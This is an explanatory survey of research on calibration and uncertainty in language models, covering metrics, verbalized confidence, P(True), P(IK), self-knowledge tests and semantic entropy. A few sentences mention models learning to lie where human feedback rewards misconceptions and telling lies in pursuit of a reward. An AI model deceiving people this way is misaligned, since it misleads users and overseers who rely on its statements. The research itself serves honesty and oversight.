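# Research on calibration and uncertainty in language models, 2021 to 2025

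## What calibration means, and why honesty researchers took it up by 2021

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters because language models answer almost any question fluently, including the ones they get wrong. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination, and readers often can't tell from the wording that it is false.

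Researchers working on this problem study whether a model has any signal of how likely it is to be wrong, whether that signal is calibrated, and whether the model reports it to the user. These questions can have different answers. For example, a model's internal numbers might distinguish good answers from bad ones while its text sounds equally sure of both.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

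A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Teaching slides from Stanford University describe generation as repeatedly computing the next token's probabilities from all the tokens before it, then sampling a token according to those probabilities.

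A setting called temperature, written τ, changes the sampling. The program divides each logit z by τ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model at temperature τ = 1 gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20%. At τ = 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at τ = 2 it becomes 67 to 33. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Low temperatures favour tokens that were already likely, and near zero the model almost always picks the top one. High temperatures shift probability to rare tokens, and Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Text Generation* that this can produce incoherent text.

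Most answers run to several tokens, and the probability of an answer Y to a question X is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

This product of token probabilities is the probability of a particular string of words, so it doesn't directly measure the model's confidence in the claim those words express. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even if the model is certain of the claim. Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this problem because the experimenter can read the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D".

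A base model, which is trained only to predict text, is penalised during training by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. On average, this penalty is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. If a model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its higher probabilities would lower the penalty, and training should already have found such an easy improvement. But the argument is about predicting text, and a model can accurately predict what people write without being right about the facts.

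A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it needs more work before it behaves like an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made some progress using only a prompt containing 4,600 words of invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a more involved method. People choose the better of two responses, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that the preference model scores highly. RLHF is one part of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It rewards answers that people prefer rather than accurate probabilities, and later studies found that it can distort confidence.

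### Calibration and telling right from wrong

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the model's confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort n answers into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin B:

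$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

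Two hypothetical models are each right on 70% of questions. Model A always gives 70% confidence. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Model B gives 90% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its right answers always get the higher number, so its AUROC is 1. But its confidence is 0.1 too low on the right answers and 0.6 too high on the wrong ones. Since 70% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.115.

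Calibration and telling right from wrong are therefore different abilities. Model B, despite its terrible ECE, is easy to repair. Reading every 90% as 100% and every 60% as 0% makes it perfect on all three measures. No relabelling can help Model A, because it gives every answer the same number. A user can rely on Model A's confidence to estimate how many of a thousand answers will need correcting, but needs Model B's to identify which ones.

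Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human tester scored 0.105 with only 70.5% correct. Stating 70% confidence on every answer would have given the tester a score of about 0.21, so much of the tester's result must come from a sense of which answers were less likely to be right. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random on four-option questions and always stating 25% confidence.

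### The first tests found poor calibration

Guo and colleagues had found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Adding depth or width also made the ECE worse. The simplest fix they tested, temperature scaling, worked best. It fits a single number τ on held-out examples and divides the logits by it. Dividing by τ leaves the top answer unchanged.

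In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Jiang, Araki and colleagues examined whether language models had the same fault. They tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering, mostly using versions further trained on that task. For multiple-choice questions, they divided the probability of each candidate answer by the total for all candidates. Their answer to whether the resulting probabilities were well calibrated was "a relatively emphatic no". Most were close to 0 or 1, whether or not the model answered correctly. For a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put essentially all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis.

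Their main experiments used UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained further on question-answering data. They tried two kinds of remedy. The first retrains the model on sets of candidate answers, using either a "softmax" objective, which raises the correct candidate's share of the probability, or a "margin" objective, which penalises any wrong candidate whose score comes too close to the correct one's. The second leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence or changes its input. To correct the confidence, they used temperature scaling and decision trees fed with features such as question length. They also added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer, because an answer's probability depended heavily on its wording. For one question, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Finally, they added the opening of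 a relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

The table gives the ECE on a group of multiple-choice datasets not used for the fitting, and on the much harder exam questions of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU, 2020), which cover 57 subjects.

| Method | ECE, held-back datasets | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, unmodified | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Softmax retraining | 0.065 | 0.161 |
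| Margin retraining | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| Margin + temperature | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Margin + decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| Margin + paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| Margin + Wikipedia text | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| Margin + temperature, paraphrases and Wikipedia text | 0.044 | 0.079 |

On MMLU, fitting a single number, the temperature, worked about as well as combining all the remedies, and it didn't lower accuracy. The full combination lowered accuracy on the held-back datasets from 76.9% to 74.8%. The remedies barely helped when the model had to pick its answer out of a passage, reducing the ECE from 0.114 to 0.103 at best. Distribution shift, a difference between the questions used for fitting and those used for testing, also hurt calibration. The fitted temperature was 1.35, but the held-back datasets needed 1.13, so the correction was too strong and turned the model from overconfident to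 underconfident.

Jiang and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE, and as Model A shows, a low ECE is not evidence that a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. They also binned every candidate answer, including those the model gave a low probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that counting only the top answer gave a larger ECE in their own tests, so the two papers' ECE figures cannot be compared directly.

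GPT-3, a far larger base model, did no better on MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* found that its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and that the two were only weakly related when the prompt had no worked examples. But there were already signs that larger language models might be better calibrated. An 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.095 for the smaller version, the reverse of the pattern in image classifiers. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* reported that Gopher, a large base model from the AI company DeepMind, was well calibrated on MMLU, which suggested that poor calibration was not a fixed property of language models.

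### What honesty asks of a model

By 2021, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, had also become interested in calibration, partly because people who oversee a model have to decide how much to rely on its outputs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists calibration as an open problem for that reason. It calls for calibrated confidence in free-form sentences and paragraphs, and on inputs unlike the training data, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. Lin and colleagues add that some statements, such as economic forecasts, can't yet be checked, so users have little besides the model's stated confidence to judge them by.

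The other reason was honesty, which Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish from truthfulness in *Truthful AI*. A truthful system mostly avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system never asserts what it does not believe. They propose holding AI systems to truthfulness, because outsiders can check a statement against the world but have no agreed way to determine what a system believes. They also warn that if training rewards both honesty and stating some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

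Since no system can always be right, Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. To follow this rule, a system must be aware of what it does and does not know, so that it can flag its doubt or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Even a statement that is more likely true than false could break the rule if its phrasing suggests far more confidence than it deserves. Evans and colleagues also wanted systems to be well calibrated and open about the limits of their knowledge, but they treated this as part of a wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", that they thought too vague to enforce.

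Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted assistants to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their definition of honesty included calibration, so a model that claims 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. They went further than Evans and colleagues by also asking a model to be honest about its own abilities, its level of knowledge and, as far as it has access to it, its internal state. Sounding like a humble expert does not meet this standard. For example, a model that imitates human text might imply that it can book a flight because the people in its training data can.

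Two papers from 2022 sharpened the definition. For Lin and colleagues, a model is honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent any of it. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella for five overlapping ideas:

- truthfulness: the system gives factually accurate information
- calibration: its probabilities match how often things turn out to be so
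- self-knowledge: it knows what it knows and can predict its own behaviour
- explainability: it reveals its reasoning completely and faithfully
- non-deceptiveness: it does not learn to lie, even where human feedback would reward a pleasant misconception

The list folds in truthfulness, which Evans and colleagues had taken pains to keep apart from honesty.

### The calibrated imitator

Calibration is the easiest item on that list to measure, but Lin and colleagues explain why it cannot serve as a test for the rest. The formula for calibration uses only stated confidence and outcomes, not the model's internal state. Suppose a model copies a well-calibrated person, giving the answers she would give with the confidence she would state. If she is right on 60% of the questions where she says 60%, so is the model. Yet on some of those questions, the model's internal state might single out a different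 answer that is correct. The stated 60% would then misrepresent the model's own knowledge, even though it accurately describes hers. A model could also be poorly calibrated while faithfully reporting its internal confidence, if that confidence is far too high.

Lin and colleagues reply that imitating human confidence would be hard to keep up in practice, because a model's strengths differ from a person's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. A model that copied human confidence would be too unsure about security and too sure about arithmetic. They therefore argue that if GPT-3 is well calibrated across diverse questions after training on its own record of right and wrong answers, it "seems unlikely" to be misrepresenting its confidence.

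The reply has force only where people and models fail on different questions. It also doesn't rule out that a model has learned which kinds of question are generally hard and bases its confidence on that, rather than on whether it knows the answer to the question at hand. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own results and compared two differently trained models to probe it. They also note that base models learn by imitating human writing, and that tests scored against accepted answers cannot separate "the truth" from "what humans say". The two differ when a system knows something that people do not, and confidence copied from humans would mislead most in those cases.

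## 2022: Training and asking models to judge their own answers

In 2022, two groups tested whether a language model can estimate the chance that its own answer is right. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their answers were true and used the probability they assigned to "true" as the measure of confidence. The same group also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. All of these methods gave informative confidence on at least some kinds of question. A model that had only learned which questions are hard could do the same, and both groups tried to rule out that explanation.

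### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and how the numbers are written, so some are predictably harder than others. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Smaller models got so many answers wrong that they would have been reasonably calibrated if they had always stated 0% confidence.

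For the training data, they drew 100 questions from each addition and subtraction sub-task, about 10,000 in all, and collected GPT-3's answers. They gave each answer a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 19% of a certain kind of rounding problem right, all 100 answers to such problems were labeled "19%", including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to produce the label from the question and answer. In another version, the labels were five words that stood for five ranges of confidence. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than words like "lowest" and "highest".

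Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are imperfect. The labels train GPT-3 to estimate how hard a type of question is for it, rather than whether a particular answer is right. Most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3, so "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label even though GPT-3 is very likely to get it right. On a sub-task with 50% accuracy, training would even penalise GPT-3 for correctly stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, because the label is always 50%. After about 2,700 examples, further training brought GPT-3 closer to the labels without improving its confidence in individual answers, so Lin and colleagues stopped there.

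They compared this verbalized confidence with two measures taken from token probabilities. The answer logit is, despite its name, the normalised probability of the answer, and it needs no training. For the indirect logit, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on whether each individual answer was correct, then appended "True/false:" to the answer and read the probability of "True".

The training questions were all addition and subtraction, and the test questions were of other kinds. Multi-answer questions have many correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208?") and are much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. Multiply-divide questions have one correct answer and are harder than the training questions. The mean squared error below is the Brier score, and the calibration error is an ECE with equally filled bins. Both are multiplied by 100, and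 lower is better.

| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Verbalized numbers clearly performed best on Multi-answer. The answer logit is at a disadvantage there, because a model that could name any of dozens of primes gives each one a low probability, however confident it is that its choice is prime. The indirect logit doesn't have this disadvantage, but it did only slightly better than a constant. On Multiply-divide, verbalized numbers did worse than both logit measures and no better than the constant.

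The advantage of verbalized numbers on Multi-answer also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, verbalized numbers scored 36.3 on Multi-answer, hardly better than the untrained answer logit. Confidence above 50% was rare in that training set but appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks.

Lin and colleagues also tried teaching GPT-3 this with labelled examples in the prompt, instead of fine-tuning it on thousands. They chose a new random set of examples for each question and calculated the model's confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely confidence tokens. Calibration was visibly poor with few examples, began to improve at 25, and was close to the fine-tuned model's at 50. Because 50 examples cover only a tiny part of the range of tasks, they argue that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right,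 and learned from the examples which ones to use.

They also tested two simpler explanations for GPT-3's stated confidence. One is that GPT-3 merely restates its answer logit. In that case, stated confidence and the logit should do well and badly on the same sub-tasks, but their performance was only modestly correlated across Multiply-divide. The other is that GPT-3 relies on simple cues, such as large numbers being harder. To check this, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error on Multiply-divide was 17.7, compared with 12.7 for the version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in words. On Multi-answer, the regression did almost as well as GPT-3 on squared error (29.7 against 29.0), but its calibration error was worse (31.2 against 24.0). The results rule out these cues as a full explanation,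 but GPT-3 may still rely on more sophisticated cues to difficulty.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions, labeling the options with letters and measuring the probability the model assigned to each letter. In this format, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on MMLU, BIG-Bench (a collection of varied tasks), and even TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full.

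A model can do well on such tests by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration on MMLU both dropped sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and it still did so when given 20 worked examples. The model did better when shown a single human-written answer and asked whether it was true or false. Its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

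This true/false format can also be applied to a model's own answers, which gives the measure called P(True):

1. The model answers a question, with the answer sampled at temperature 1.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
3. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

It is nearly the same quantity as the indirect logit, but obtained by prompting rather than fine-tuning.

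Without worked examples from the task at hand, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Values tended to be near 50%, and almost all arithmetic answers got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Correct answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Self-evaluation is difficult partly because a model's own mistakes are ones it found plausible. Answers from a smaller model were easier for models of every size to judge.

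Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved performance on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer code and written-out solutions to maths problems. In the example prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model must judge "James Monroe". Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. With this help, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

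P(True) is still a judgement about the world, because the model is given a proposed answer and can check it as it could check anyone else's. To study a model's self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues withheld the proposed answer.

### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, is an estimate the model makes before writing anything. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. If, for example, 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output head, a small component that produces a single probability instead of a next token, and trained it together with the rest of the model. The estimate comes from the last token of the question.

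Unlike the CalibratedMath labels, these labels describe individual questions, but they do not distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) generalized to other tasks. LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage, and GSM8K contains maths word problems. For AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

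| Test questions | AUROC: trained on trivia | AUROC: trained on first four tasks | Brier: trained on trivia | Brier: trained on first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

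A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate, so its Brier score on arithmetic was much worse than after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to everything, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a method that doesn't require retraining the model. After the model had read a question, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, predicted whether it would answer correctly. Probes fitted on trivia also worked on other knowledge datasets, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They predicted correct answers better than the confidence that the models stated in words.

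P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model had been trained only on questions without added context. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore reflects more than a question's topic. But an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader, so this doesn't show that P(IK) tracks what the model itself knows rather than how easy the question is in general.

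### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its sense of how hard a question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but had learned from different text. Each was trained to predict the probability that it could answer a trivia question correctly, called P(IK). The informative questions were those that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's.

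Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same group, so it contains some information specific to the model. The amount is small, because the gaps were only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points. A model with good self-knowledge would have put the two groups far apart, since it answered all of one correctly and all of the other wrongly. The models agreed on most other questions, where an estimate of general difficulty would work well for both. P(IK) could therefore have a high AUROC on the full test while mostly tracking how hard a question is for any model.

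Even the small gap could arise without a model detecting whether it has a particular fact. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) shows that error predictors can exploit features of the question. A predictor might learn that a model is good at science and bad at history, or that guessing succeeds half the time on yes/no questions. Models A and B were trained on different text and were probably strong in different subjects, which anyone could identify from a record of their results.

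For a fairer test of whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own success, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models, A and B, on the same records. Both were trained to predict A's success, and then both to predict B's. They did equally well on A's results, with an AUROC of 0.863, but on B's results, B reached 0.872 and A only 0.846. B might be the better predictor in general, but averaging the two comparisons cancels out any such advantage and leaves one of about 0.013 for predicting oneself.

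*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with larger assistant models on MMLU. Seeing only the question, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Always predicting success would do as well, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so AUROC is more informative. In predicting Llama's success, Llama had an AUROC of 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. In predicting Qwen's success, Qwen had 0.763 and Llama 0.732. The same averaging gives a self-advantage of just over 0.01 for this pair, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the paper.

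Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. When the predictor could also see the answer, its general ability mattered much more than which model had written the answer. Without any training for the task, Mistral-7B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.633, while the stronger Qwen3-8B judged Mistral's answers with an AUROC of 0.844.

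In April 2026, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argued in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Two models both succeed or both fail on 75% to 80% of questions, so signs that one model knows an answer also help predict whether the other will answer correctly. The researchers fitted probes to the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, again using only the question. On full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states did better for factual questions but not for maths. This factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal from recalling a specific fact.

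The advantage was small, though, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on the two largest factual datasets, including for a 32-billion-parameter model added as a check. The reported figures also imply that the probes on a model's own states reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, little better than guessing. Selecting questions on which the models disagree also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that the other model knows the answer is now evidence that the model being judged got it wrong.

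Confidence measures that don't involve training a predictor also reflect how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded competition maths problems without changing their meaning and recorded how often a model's answer changed. This frequency correlated with the share of other models that failed the problem (0.53 to 0.56), and still did when they counted only problems the model had answered correctly (0.42 to 0.55).

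Results conflict on whether models can predict other aspects of their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

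The best evidence that confidence reflects more than difficulty comes from newer models. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method finds similar past tasks on which a model stated similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The model then uses this record to revise its confidence. Replacing the record with another model's lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. To control for difficulty, they compared only questions that the same number of the other three models had answered correctly. The method still had an AUROC of 0.79, and the AUROC of the models' stated confidence without the record was only 0.05 lower.

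An AUROC of about 0.74 is well above chance, so shared difficulty probably doesn't fully explain these models' confidence. But counting successes among three other models gives only four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ in difficulty. The models also stated their confidence after doing the task and reviewing the result, when they may have noticed flaws that another model would notice too. This makes the test closer to one of P(True) than of P(IK).

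## 2023 and 2024: Measuring uncertainty over meanings

The methods of 2022 relied on a model's judgement of its own answers. Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that has learned the capital of France should answer "Paris" every time, while a model that is guessing might answer "Rome" and then "Berlin". But as Lin and colleagues had pointed out, a model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A measure that compares strings would indicate uncertainty even though the model is only unsure how to phrase its answer.

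### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring the spread of a model's answers over meanings. They used entropy, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
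3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the totals.

The result is the semantic entropy of the question x, where c is a group of answers s that share a meaning:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of

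$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.94$$

The first two answers mean the same thing, so the method combines them into one group with probability 0.9. The entropy falls to

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$$

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to combine and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each can be inferred from the other. "In Paris" entails "in France" but not the reverse, so those two answers go into different groups. Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to recognise it. They gave the model the question together with each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. The resulting groups matched human labels about 93% of the time on trivia answers and 95% on answers about a passage.

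### Three ways to estimate it

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so semantic entropy has to be estimated from a sample. Kuhn and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the group probabilities:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here |C| is the number of groups. This formula gives every group the same weight, however rare it is. In the Paris example it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because "London" counts as much as "Paris".

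Correcting for answer length created a second problem. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often replace an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. These adjusted values no longer add up to 1 across all possible answers, so the total for a group of answers with the same meaning can exceed 1. For example, two wordings of "Paris" with adjusted values of 0.9 each would give their group a "probability" of 1.8.

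Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, fixed both problems. They divided each group's value by the total for all the groups, and weighted each logarithm by the result:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \bar{p}_i \log \bar{p}_i, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j \mid x)}$$

They also introduced a discrete version that uses each group's share of the sampled answers instead of token probabilities. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.33. It is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. It performed about as well as the full version.

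### The 2023 results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA, whose questions have to be answered from memory, and CoQA, whose questions come with a passage to consult. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for predicting which of the largest model's answers were right. When the model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

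Semantic entropy improved only slightly on length-adjusted ordinary entropy, scoring 0.828 against 0.802 on TriviaQA and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA. It beat P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, by much more. But P(True) was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Kadavath and colleagues had used it with a larger model, of 52 billion parameters, and twice as many worked examples.

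A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, since lower temperatures produced answers that were too alike and higher ones produced more errors. At 1.5, many answers were nonsense, and the grouping was right only 61% of the time.

### Confabulations and the larger test of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues said more specifically that the method should catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and at other times incorrectly answer KRAS G12D. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic errors of reasoning. A model can repeat all of these consistently, and the answer then looks reliable because semantic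 entropy is low.

The semantic entropy experiments used six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths word problems. The models answered in full sentences, without supporting passages. For each question, a model generated ten answers at temperature 1, which were used to compute semantic entropy, and an eleventh at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against the reference answer.

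| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

The classifier was a simplified form of P(IK), which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It used the model's internal activations and did worse on datasets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Its lead over ordinary entropy was about four times its lead on TriviaQA in 2023. Full sentences can be reworded in more ways than short phrases, which probably explains part of the difference.

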